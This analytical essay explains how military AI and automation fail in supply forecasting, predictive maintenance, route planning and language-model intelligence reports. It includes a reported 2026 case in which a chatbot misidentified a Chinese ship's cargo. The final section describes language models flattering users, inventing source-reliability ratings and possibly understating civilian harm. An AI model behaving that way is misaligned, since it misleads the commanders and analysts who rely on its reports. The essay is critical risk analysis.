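# How Military AI Systems Fail: Logistics, Targeting, Navigation and Air Defence, and Why the Consequences Differ

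## How military AI systems fail and how the damage is measured

Armed forces use software to plan supply, sort intelligence, pick targets, steer drones and run air defences. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI) that learned its behaviour from data, and much is older automation that follows written rules. If a planning program underestimates how many spare parts a base will need, a truck stays in the workshop until the next delivery. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery acted on their computer's recommendation and shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen.

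The two mistakes were similar, in that a computer misjudged something and people relied on the result. The damage differed because of what the software controlled and how much time people had to correct it. Comparing such cases across a whole military requires terms for the kinds of mistakes and a way to measure the harm.

### What counts as a failure

Engineers have separate words for the stages by which something goes wrong. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes them from an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. An error is a wrong state of the system, or a human action, that leads to an incorrect result. A fault is the form that an error takes in the software. A failure happens when the system can no longer do a required job, or can no longer do it within specified limits. A failure mode is the way the failure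 shows itself, or more plainly, a particular way in which a system stops doing what it is meant to do. Suppose a programmer confuses boxes of twelve with single items. That slip is the error, and the wrong conversion in the code is the fault. When a base needs 144 filters and the program sends 12, the system has failed, and its failure mode is under-ordering. (In statistics "error" also means any wrong output, whatever caused it, and error rates use the word in that wider sense.)

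By this definition, a system fails only if it falls outside limits that somebody has set. Khlaaf therefore distinguishes meeting a specification from being safe, which in engineering means not harming people, property or the environment. A system can do such harm while working as its designers intended. For example, if an air-defence computer is designed to recommend firing at anything with the flight profile of a missile, it meets its specification even when the object is a friendly jet.

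Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, lists causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the latest edition carried the list over from 2012: human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattacks, supply-chain tampering, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (replacing it with a false one), decoys, and unanticipated situations. All of these could also affect a system that doesn't use machine learning.

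### Advice and action, rules and learning

Much military software consists of decision-support systems, which only analyse data and recommend actions to the people who formally decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when developers built them as elaborate decision trees. Today's versions filter sensor data, build a picture of the battlefield and rank possible courses of action.

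An autonomous function is a task, such as steering or firing, that a machine carries out without a person approving each step. The most disputed example is the autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon defined in 2012 as a weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

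Errors in military AI can be usefully distinguished by what a person must do to stop them. Bad advice does no harm until somebody acts on it, so hesitation is a safeguard, whereas an error in an autonomous function causes harm unless somebody intervenes in time. The same equipment can fall into either category (the Patriot has a manual and an automatic mode), and the boundary between them is changing. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes current practice as a person initiating each action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

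Definitions written for weapons can also fit advisory systems badly. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 directive's term "unintended engagement", which means the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. A commander who approves a strike on a building because an outdated record lists it as a barracks does intend to hit that building, so it is debatable whether the strike counts as an unintended engagement.

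Military software also differs in where its behaviour comes from. In rule-based automation, people write the rules. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a military success of this approach, the program that planned logistics for Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. The program reportedly repaid thirty years of Pentagon spending on AI research within months. The Patriot software of 2003 was also rule-based. When such a system goes wrong, an investigator can in principle find the badly written or missing rule.

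A machine-learning system contains no such rule. Its developers choose a flexible function and adjust its parameters until the outputs match a set of examples, the training data. For a task like "tank or no tank", the function estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method by fitting a curve through eleven points from a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the curve, so it departs from the parabola but still gives a value at every position. Similarly, an image detector that meets an object unlike anything in its training data still returns a label, sometimes with high confidence. Techniques for estimating how uncertain a label is require computing power and expertise, and commercial systems often lack them. Nearly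 all deployed models also stop learning once training ends, so a mistake that operators discover will recur unless someone retrains or replaces the model.

Hardware parts break at random, and a manufacturer can measure the average time between breakdowns. Software fails systematically, whenever the circumstances that trigger a fault recur, so Khlaaf argues that counting random breakdowns misses the design flaws that matter. Engineers deal with such flaws in ordinary software by designing and checking the code rigorously. This is much less effective for machine learning, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it will learn.

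Many products combine machine learning with ordinary automation. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, in which learned models pick out vehicles and buildings in sensor data and rules set by the user then trigger alerts. A bad alert could be a failure of machine learning, ordinary automation, the people who set the rule, or a combination of these.

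### Wrong outputs and where they come from

Any system that looks for threats or targets can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of a threat or target that is not there, such as an airliner flagged as a missile. A false negative is a missed threat or target, such as a launcher hidden under netting. Operators can often trade one for the other by adjusting the alarm threshold, but a setting that catches more launchers will also flag more lorries as launchers.

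Several different causes can produce either result. One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and those in which it is used, as when a detector trained on desert photographs is used in snow. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, expects this problem to be permanent because a battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and test a system. Khlaaf suggests borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, which is to write down the operating conditions a system is designed for and assess its risks within them. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm.

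The input may be out of date, such as a map that still shows a bridge destroyed last week, or the software may corrupt it during processing. Khlaaf cites a case in which a calculation returned "not a number", a placeholder for an undefined value, and caused uncontrolled acceleration. An adversary may also deceive the system, for example with an inflatable tank. A system can also work as designed but have the wrong goal. A route planner told only to save fuel will send every convoy down the same short road, making them easy to ambush.

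Learned systems can make errors that look absurd to a person, which makes them hard to foresee. In an example from Stadelmann and colleagues, a riddle mentions a surgeon "who is the boy's father" and asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents, replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Its training text contained many versions of an old riddle in which that is the right answer, and the model gave the familiar answer despite the wording of the question.

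Low error rates can also mislead when a task has many steps. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an industrial inspection system whose model is right on 95% of single images, but inspecting one large item can take 30 images. If mistakes on different images are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. But images of one object often share the same bad light or awkward angle, so mistakes would tend to cluster and the true figure would probably be lower, though still far above 5%.

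### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

The share of real targets among all the objects a system looks at is the base rate. It decides how far anyone should trust an alarm, and it is a property of the surroundings that no improvement in the software can alter. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real targets that the system finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

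share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads of a district and 50 of them are missile launchers. A system that finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles would correctly flag 45 launchers, miss 5, and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 other vehicles. Slightly more than half of its roughly 93 flags would be wrong.

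The same system classifies almost 95% of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. A system that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 95%, because 950 of the vehicles are not launchers, but it would find none of the 50 launchers. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a system finds rare objects.

The share of flags that are correct depends strongly on the base rate of launchers. If half the vehicles were launchers, as they might be on a test range, about 95% of flags would be correct. If only 5 in 1,000 were, about 8% of flags would be correct with the same software. To raise the share to 90% in the original example, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to roughly 0.5%.

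Real ratios can be far more lopsided. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic-missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, according to a Defense Science Board figure reported by Brookings. A classifier that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have produced 41 false alarms, compared with those nine attacks.

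### How engineers rank severity

Measuring damage takes more than counting errors, and the American military has a standard method for it, MIL-STD-882. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to build in system safety in accordance with that standard. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is edition E with amendments called Change 1. The method covers mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The unamended edition E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sorts mishaps into four categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

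| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may send three or more people to hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
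| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Engineers then combine the category with a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable", to reach a risk rating of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic hazard is rated at least medium, even if its probability is less than one in a million, unless the designers eliminate it.

This table does not measure whether a failure causes an international crisis. A surveillance drone might stray across a border in a tense week, circle over a rival's missile base and fly home without hurting anyone or damaging anything. The table's criteria would class this as negligible, and it is arguably not a mishap at all. The standard's definition of monetary loss covers repairs, clean-up, injuries, environmental liabilities and fines, but not a failed negotiation or a mobilised army.

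An analyst could still account for the crisis, because the definition of a mishap allows for a series of events. The analyst could trace the drone's flight through a rival's retaliation to the first deaths and classify the hazard as catastrophic. But this would require estimating the probability of a foreign government's reaction, which can't be derived from equipment failure logs. The scale also doesn't distinguish between levels of severity beyond a single death, so a fatal accident in a hangar and a war between nuclear powers would both fall in the top category. The standard table contains no political criterion, though a programme could seek approval to add one through its own severity definitions, provided it derives them from the standard ones.

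Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that Change 1 added the risk of civilian harm to the foreword, included civilian harm in the definitions, and required designers to consider requirements for reducing it. The new definition covers harm to the services civilians depend on, as well as deaths and wrecked buildings. She does not list the severity table among the changes. Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) warn in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that forces can succeed tactically but fail strategically if they do not protect civilians. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition might follow. In May 2026 the Air Force was still using Change 1 in its safety instructions.

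A severity table based on deaths and dollars works reasonably well for designing equipment, which is its purpose. But its criteria ignore the political setting, so the stray drone would fall into the same category in a quiet year as it would just before a war.

### Expected harm

Severity therefore needs a broader meaning here: the harm an error does if nobody stops it, including its political effects. With that change, one can compare very different functions by a simple product:

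expected harm = chance of error × chance that nobody catches it in time × harm in that setting

The military standard combines probability with severity. This version splits the probability into the chance that a system errs and the chance that the error is not caught, because the two depend on different things. The second factor assumes an error has occurred, and the third is the average harm of the errors that are not caught.

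Suppose, for illustration, that a system misidentifies one aircraft in a hundred. During an exercise, staff have an hour to check each report and catch 99% of the mistakes, so one report in 10,000 leads to a wrong decision. In combat they have seconds and catch half, so one report in 200 leads to one. With the same software, fifty times as many errors get through in combat, and each one releases a live missile.

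The product helps organise a comparison but does not give a precise number. Lives, money and diplomatic damage have no common unit. Khlaaf regards the first factor as an open problem for machine learning, because engineers cannot yet quantify its failure rates as they do for hardware. The factors are also correlated, since combat brings unfamiliar conditions, which raise the error rate, and leaves less time for checking. Averages can hide rare disasters, so a tiny chance of an enormous loss should be considered separately. The formula describes a single decision, so the result for a system that makes thousands a day must be multiplied by the number of decisions.

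Where figures are missing, four questions about each function give a rough idea of the last two factors: how quickly an error causes harm, who is in a position to notice it, whether anyone can undo the result, and who is harmed. The second question needs care because a person who nominally checks a machine may simply accept its output, a tendency known as automation bias.

When spare parts are missing, the harm builds over days, and a second delivery fixes the problem after a mechanic notices the empty shelf. The unit that ordered the parts suffers the shortage and has every reason to complain, so the planners soon learn of their mistake. The Tornado's crew had only moments, and no later correction could help them. They served an ally, so the error was a matter between two governments as well as a loss for two families.

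## Supply, maintenance and route planning

Supply errors usually cause harm slowly, which makes logistics an attractive place to introduce AI. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) describes the existing technologies for logistics and sustainment as "relatively safe". It also argues that people underrate these tools by treating them as a way to cut office costs, when they affect how ready a force is to fight. That effect on readiness qualifies the description of them as safe, because a shortage can ground aircraft in the middle of a war.

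### Forecasting demand

A demand forecast starts from past consumption. The program estimates how many parts, litres of fuel or rounds of ammunition a unit will use each day, multiplies by the days until the next delivery, and adds a reserve for busy periods:

stock needed = daily demand × days until the next delivery + reserve

Suppose a base uses 100 fuel pumps a month, gets a delivery of 100 every 30 days and keeps a reserve of 30. With 130 pumps, it can meet demand up to 30% above normal. Then a war starts, the vehicles drive twice as far, and demand doubles to 200 a month, or about 6.7 a day. The base runs out of pumps after 19.5 days and is 70 short by the next delivery.

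This is a simple case of distribution shift. The forecast may have been right for every month on record, but all of those months were peaceful. New data corrects it slowly. If the program averages the last twelve months, one month of war raises the forecast from 100 to about 108. The correction is even smaller if the program counts pumps issued rather than pumps requested. The storeroom had only 130 to issue, so the forecast rises to just 102.5, and most of the increase in demand goes unrecorded because of the shortage. Giving recent months more weight would speed up the correction, but a single busy exercise could then fill the warehouse with unneeded pumps.

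A person who knows that a war is coming can simply double the figure. *Keeping Epic Fury alive* (Mishra, 2026), an article on American supply lines in the war with Iran, cites a serving official who said that the US Navy tries to combine the two kinds of knowledge by having a ship's company forecast its needs for fuel, ordnance and spare parts from both historical data and operational plans. The plans matter because consumption changes so much. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain, told Mishra that an aircraft carrier needs roughly a million gallons of jet fuel every three days in peacetime, and that the same amount might last only a day to a day and a half in busier operations. Demand would then double or triple, as in the example of the pumps.

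Plans help less with enemy actions. An Iranian attack on an air base in Saudi Arabia damaged several KC-135s, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Records of past flying would not have helped anyone predict that loss. Thomas Trask, a retired Air Force general, told Mishra that the tanker force was already too small to meet all the needs.

It is hard to tell how much machine learning contributes to wartime supply. In GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026), Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that the Pentagon largely uses AI for predictive maintenance, logistics and moving supplies more efficiently. Neither his remark nor the Navy official's includes an error rate or an example of a failed forecast, so they are evidence that such tools are in use, but not of how well the tools work.

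The evidence on the F-35, the American stealth fighter, is much better because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the programme for Congress. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the American fleet's mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions, fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The office that runs the programme blamed several problems, including its past underestimates of how many spare parts the full fleet would need. Its officials also said that maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, when they could have used available data to predict the best time to order.

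These were failures of human planning, and better modelling of spare parts is among the remedies. But a model also needs an accurate stock count, because without one even a perfect forecast of demand leads to a wrong order. GAO found that the Pentagon had no records showing how many F-35 parts it had bought or where all of them were.

### Predicting breakdowns

Mechanics can repair a machine after it breaks, replace parts on a fixed schedule, or replace a part when data suggests it is about to fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) compares these approaches using a tyre. If the driver waits for the tyre to burst, the blowout may damage the suspension and injure people. If the unit replaces it every 30,000 miles or three years, it may throw away a good tyre. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with records of earlier failures to estimate the best time to replace it.

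On a helicopter, for instance, sensors record how the machinery behaves in flight, and the crew or a mechanic transfers the data to a computer. Software looks for patterns that came before earlier breakdowns. If it finds one, it sends an alert, and a mechanic decides whether to act. Only some of this software uses machine learning. The process can also fail for reasons unrelated to prediction. GAO found that some Army units didn't have enough portable computers to collect the data, and some ships didn't have enough bandwidth to send it ashore.

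A false positive in this setting is a needless repair, and a false negative is a missed fault. Their costs are rarely equal, so the sensible alarm threshold differs from part to part. If *p* is the chance that a part will soon fail, an early repair is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of a breakdown > cost of an early repair

Suppose replacing a gearbox costs $50,000 and a gearbox failure would destroy a $25 million helicopter. Replacement then makes sense whenever the probability of failure is above 0.2%, even before counting the crew's lives. For a radio that costs $2,000 to replace early and $4,000 if it fails, the threshold is 50%. A well-designed program may therefore order the replacement of many gearboxes that would not have failed.

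This policy is hard on the people who carry it out because most of the parts they see are healthy. Officials from all four services told GAO that maintenance staff were sometimes sceptical of the predictions, and that overworked mechanics hesitated to fix something that was not yet broken. When the Navy first demonstrated predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. After engineers corrected the algorithms and trainers coached the crew, a second demonstration on the same ship led to more action. The first attempt failed because of both bad software and human distrust, which is the opposite of automation bias.

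Needless repairs also use up parts. Maintenance officials warned GAO that predictive maintenance may raise demand for spares in the short term. A KC-135 unit that GAO visited had no additional spares to replace parts that were predicted to fail.

Missed faults are harder to study because, as Wood and colleagues point out, a crash may destroy the sensor data along with the aircraft. A model therefore learns mostly from aircraft that returned, and the most serious kinds of failure may be the rarest in its training data. They add that war changes what counts as good maintenance. If a commander expects to lose certain vehicles within weeks, it may be right to give them only basic maintenance, but a model trained on peacetime records would keep recommending full service.

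The services still reported impressive successes to GAO. Sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. On H-1 helicopters, the Navy and Marine Corps replaced contaminated or cracked bearings and estimated that this avoided 29 emergency landings. Cracked bearings are fairly strong evidence, because anyone can inspect them after removal. Claims about savings and readiness are weaker. Army aviation officials said they lacked the metrics and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement.

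The Pentagon first told the services to adopt the method in 2002. Twenty years later, they had not fully implemented it on any of the weapon systems that GAO reviewed, and they did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts. GAO made 16 recommendations. By January 2026 it had closed nine and left seven open. Six of the open recommendations are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals or monitor results. Only the Navy had done both to GAO's satisfaction. There is little evidence about error rates because most of the services have not shown that they measure them.

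### The F-35 software that grounded working jets

Auditors counted needless groundings of the F-35. From its early years, the jet depended on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) for maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) explains that certain parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, and that policy clears a jet for flight only if ALIS holds the record of every such part. When a record was missing or corrupt, ALIS signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, even if mechanics knew that the part was sound and correctly fitted.

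The automation here was ordinary, and its rule was reasonable, since a part of unknown age may be dangerous. It failed because the records were poor. Of 263 spare parts that arrived at one location in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. Staff at one base reported between 0 and 400 record problems a week over six months in 2019. Another location lost 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of possible flight hours, to groundings while it waited for answers to ALIS-related requests. Most of those requests concerned these records.

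People worked around the software. Squadron leaders could accept the risk and let a jet fly despite faulty records, and at one base they commonly did so with more than 20 on a single aircraft. Staff also kept their own spreadsheets, which took an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year at one location. Users told GAO that someone could overlook a critical item in a spreadsheet, and that squadrons used to ignoring false alerts might ignore a real one.

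War would make this worse. One commander said he generally required his staff to resolve data problems before a flight, but in wartime his squadron would fly with missing or inaccurate data and accept the risk. In peacetime, then, bad records mainly produce false positives, which reduce flying. In war, the same records would contribute to missed faults, because the commander would override the alerts and could accept a worn-out part along with the sound ones.

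The Pentagon has been replacing ALIS with an upgrade, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). GAO asked in 2014 for a way to measure the system's performance, and the Pentagon documented one in April 2026. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop in the F-35's mission capable rate to scarce parts, corrosion work, and new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their own software was late, so the drop by itself is not evidence against ODIN.

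### Choosing a route

A route-planning program divides the road network into segments, gives each a cost, and searches for the cheapest way through. A simple cost is

cost of a route = travel time + *w* × danger

Danger is the estimated chance, in percentage points, that a mine or ambush hits the convoy. The weight *w* is how many extra minutes of driving the commander would accept to avoid one percentage point of danger. In this invented example, *w* is 10. The threat map rates two roads as equally safe, but its entry for the river road is five days old, and the enemy mined that road last night.

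| Road | Travel time | Danger on the map | Cost from the map | True danger | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 60 minutes | 1% | 70 | 20% | 260 |
| Hill road | 100 minutes | 1% | 110 | 1% | 110 |

The program sends the convoy down the river road. Its arithmetic is correct and would pass any test that used the same map. A more cautious commander would get the same answer at any value of *w*, because the map assigns both roads the same danger and the river road is 40 minutes faster.

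It helps to treat old information as a danger in itself. Suppose the program adds one percentage point to a road's score for each day since anyone checked it, and chooses the road with the lower score. If a patrol drove the hill road this morning, its score stays at 110 while the river road's rises to 120, so the convoy goes through the hills. Under this rule, convoys will also avoid safe roads that nobody has patrolled lately. The rule also doesn't help against mines that the enemy lays an hour after the patrol has passed.

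### The wrong turn at Nasiriyah

People also make route errors without planning software, and one from the invasion of Iraq provides a benchmark for the harm such errors can cause. On 23 March 2003, part of the 507th Maintenance Company, which repaired vehicles and equipment for a Patriot battalion, drove into the city of Nasiriyah by mistake. The U.S. Army's *Attack on the 507th Maintenance Company* reconstructs how the convoy got there.

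The plan was to follow Route Blue, turn onto Route Jackson, which passed southwest of the city, and rejoin Blue further on. The company commander had highlighted only Route Blue on his map and believed it was his assigned route. He also had a commercial satellite navigation receiver, with an arrow that gave the direction and distance to a point west of the city. The receiver apparently worked, but the arrow did not show which roads to take.

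Several checks could have caught the mistake. The commander recalled confirming with the battalion he was following that the route had not changed, which was true but did not reveal that he had the wrong route. The Army found that nobody had held a rehearsal in which he would have repeated the plan back. The plan also called for soldiers at the junction to direct traffic onto Jackson, but when the convoy arrived at about one in the morning, there was no longer a formal control post. He recalled that Americans at the junction correctly confirmed that Blue continued north, which did not reveal the mistake either.

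By then the convoy was far behind the main column and out of radio contact with it. Most of the soldiers had slept only a few hours in three days. At about six, the commander missed a left turn where Route Blue turned west, and led 18 vehicles straight on across the Euphrates. Iraqi forces attacked at about seven. Of the 33 soldiers, 11 died, and nine of the 22 survivors were wounded. The Army also counts seven captured and 16 who rejoined friendly forces, which with the 11 dead makes 34. One soldier was probably counted as both captured and dead, since ICT's *Report recounts last hours of Pfc. Lori Piestewa* says Piestewa died after her capture.

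This was a human failure, and software might have prevented it. A navigation program with the correct route would probably have raised an alarm at the first junction. But if someone had loaded the route that the commander had highlighted, the program would have guided the convoy past that junction, and the first alarm would have come five hours later, at the missed left turn. Someone still has to check that the planned route is correct, because such a program only detects departures from it.

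### When supply errors are hard to undo

The harm at Nasiriyah followed unusually quickly for a supply error. Stocks normally give people time to correct a mistake, an empty shelf is hard to overlook, and a mechanic can inspect a part before replacing it. These safeguards depend on the error being local, the data being reported honestly, and no opponent reacting to what the supply system does.

When many units rely on the same forecast, an error in it can leave them all short at once. Suppose ten bases each normally need 100 pumps and hold 130. If one base suddenly needs 200, the other nine have 270 to spare and can send the missing 70. If war doubles demand at all ten, they need 2,000 pumps and have 1,300, so no base has any to lend. They must wait for factories to supply more, and GAO reports that the wait for spare parts ranges from days to years.

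The F-35 comes close to this situation because its users worldwide share a common supply of parts. In 2025, the main contractor found 48 parts for which suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand. According to GAO, the programme office aims for a mission capable rate of 80% by 2030, and its recovery plan needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. The shortage is reversible, but a war could start before the parts arrive. A shared maintenance model carries a similar risk. If it overestimates how long a part can safely last, and every unit extends its inspection schedule, the whole fleet will pass the safe limit at about the same time.

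An enemy who tampered with maintenance or route data could exploit safety rules. Under the ALIS rule, a missing record could ground a jet. An intruder who deleted records could in principle have grounded many aircraft without damaging any, and in 2020 all F-35 data passed through a single contractor-owned central unit. Mass deletion would have been obvious, though, and commanders could have overridden the alerts, as they already did. Subtle changes are more dangerous. If an intruder added 200 hours to the recorded remaining life of a worn part, the record would look complete and no alert would appear. Similarly, a false entry on a threat map could steer a convoy towards an ambush.

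The third condition fails when an opponent is watching. An army needs fuel, ammunition and medical supplies near the front before it can attack, so a rival has good reason to track them. A forecasting program might mistake a large exercise for a lasting rise in demand and order three times the usual ammunition to depots near a tense border. To the supply staff, this is an expensive surplus that they can send back next month. The rival can see the lorries by satellite but not the reason for them, and its intelligence may also be wrong (the next section describes a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo). If the rival responds by putting its forces on alert or moving troops, sending the ammunition back will not necessarily reverse those steps.

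## Intelligence reports and battle plans written with language models

Analysts and staff officers spend much of their day reading and writing documents, and language models can do both within seconds. The models' mistakes reach commanders as ordinary prose, often indistinguishable from the facts around them. They can therefore be harder to notice than a supply error that leaves a mechanic with an empty shelf.

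### From a question to a finished report

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an enemy brigade is about to leave its barracks. The software first searches a store of documents. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then retrieves the passages closest to the question. The language model takes the question and these passages as input and writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates

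p(next token | instructions, question, retrieved passages, answer so far)

and the software picks a likely candidate. Training shifts these probabilities towards text like that in the training examples and towards answers that human raters preferred. Such text is often true, which makes the tools useful, but nothing in the calculation checks it against the world.

In this invented case, the search finds three passages. An intercepted message shows that the brigade ordered twice its usual diesel. A note on a satellite photograph taken through cloud describes some vehicles near the barracks as "possibly" tank transporters. A newspaper mentions a general's visit. The search misses a notice of the brigade's yearly exercise because the notice uses the brigade's nickname. The search could also return two reports based on the same intercept, and the model might present them as independent confirmation.

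When the model combines the passages, it may write that the brigade ordered the diesel for a move to the border, though no passage gives that reason for the order. An unsupported link like this is harder to catch than an invented fact, because a reader who checks the sources will find both the diesel and the vehicles there.

Summarising a report can remove its expressions of uncertainty. If some vehicles are 60% likely to be transporters, and transporters would mean a 70% chance of a move to the border, the chance that the vehicles are transporters and a move is planned is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A summary that leaves out "possibly" states as fact a claim that is more likely wrong than right.

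The analyst may also ask the model to rank options, such as watching the brigade, blocking the road or bombing the fuel depot. If the analyst asks how to stop the brigade's attack, the question assumes that an attack is coming, and the model may accept that assumption. Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. A Princeton paper described in Defense One (2026) found that sycophantic chatbots give people false confidence and keep them within their existing beliefs. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the military example of a system that might understate expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

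Finally, the model drafts the report. If the template has a line for the source's reliability and no passage supplies a rating, the model may invent a plausible one. People call such inventions hallucinations, and many use the word for any confident but false output.

An analyst could catch most of these mistakes by reading the original documents, but people seem to read them less once they have the tool. According to Defense One, Wharton researchers found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

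### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on anonymous sources.

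Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

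The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's opening paragraphs, in which four sources described the plans to intercept. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the intelligence report more closely and discovered the use of AI and the chatbot's mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

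One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". Officials had checked the first claim, but the second is a judgement about how China would have reacted. CNN wrote that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have escalated into armed conflict. The Maritime Executive predicted a significant diplomatic incident, with a broader conflict possible in the wrong circumstances. Nobody can test either forecast, and a boarding could have led to a furious protest with no shots fired.

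Some of the news coverage overstated the evidence, as a careless intelligence summary would. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* both attribute the remark about war to a second source, which makes one person's opinion look like agreement between two people. TechRadar's headline also described components of a weapons programme as "nuclear arms on board".

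The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a query from the news agency AFP. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, the Chinese reaction came from academics. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned of the risks of putting speed before verification.

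CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The missing cargo details matter more, because without them it is impossible to say whether the chatbot invented a fact or drew an unsupported link between real ones, such as an innocent machine part and an intercepted conversation. Either way, a language model produced the false identification, an analyst passed it on, and the officials who received it began an operation before checking it.

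Base rates are another reason for suspicion. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a tool recognises every such ship but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Out of 10,000 ships, it would flag one correctly and about ten wrongly, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. A claim about such a rare cargo therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim that a ship is carrying cement. However, the analyst was not checking ships at random, and the original intelligence may have given good reason for interest in this one.

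### Why the report looked reliable

The finished document was, in The Maritime Executive's words, "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that military decision-makers are used to trusting standard reports.

That trust was fairly reasonable when people wrote every report. A properly formatted report could still be wrong, but its author had at least learned the format and spent some time with the evidence. A language model can put any claim into the same format within seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone did this work. Readers can't tell from the usual headings and tone when the central claim came from a chatbot.

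Using AI twice also doesn't provide a second opinion. A model asked to format a finding is being asked to present it well, and may have no access to the manifest or the intercepts behind it. The second pass can even hide uncertainty by replacing hesitant phrases with the firm style of an official document.

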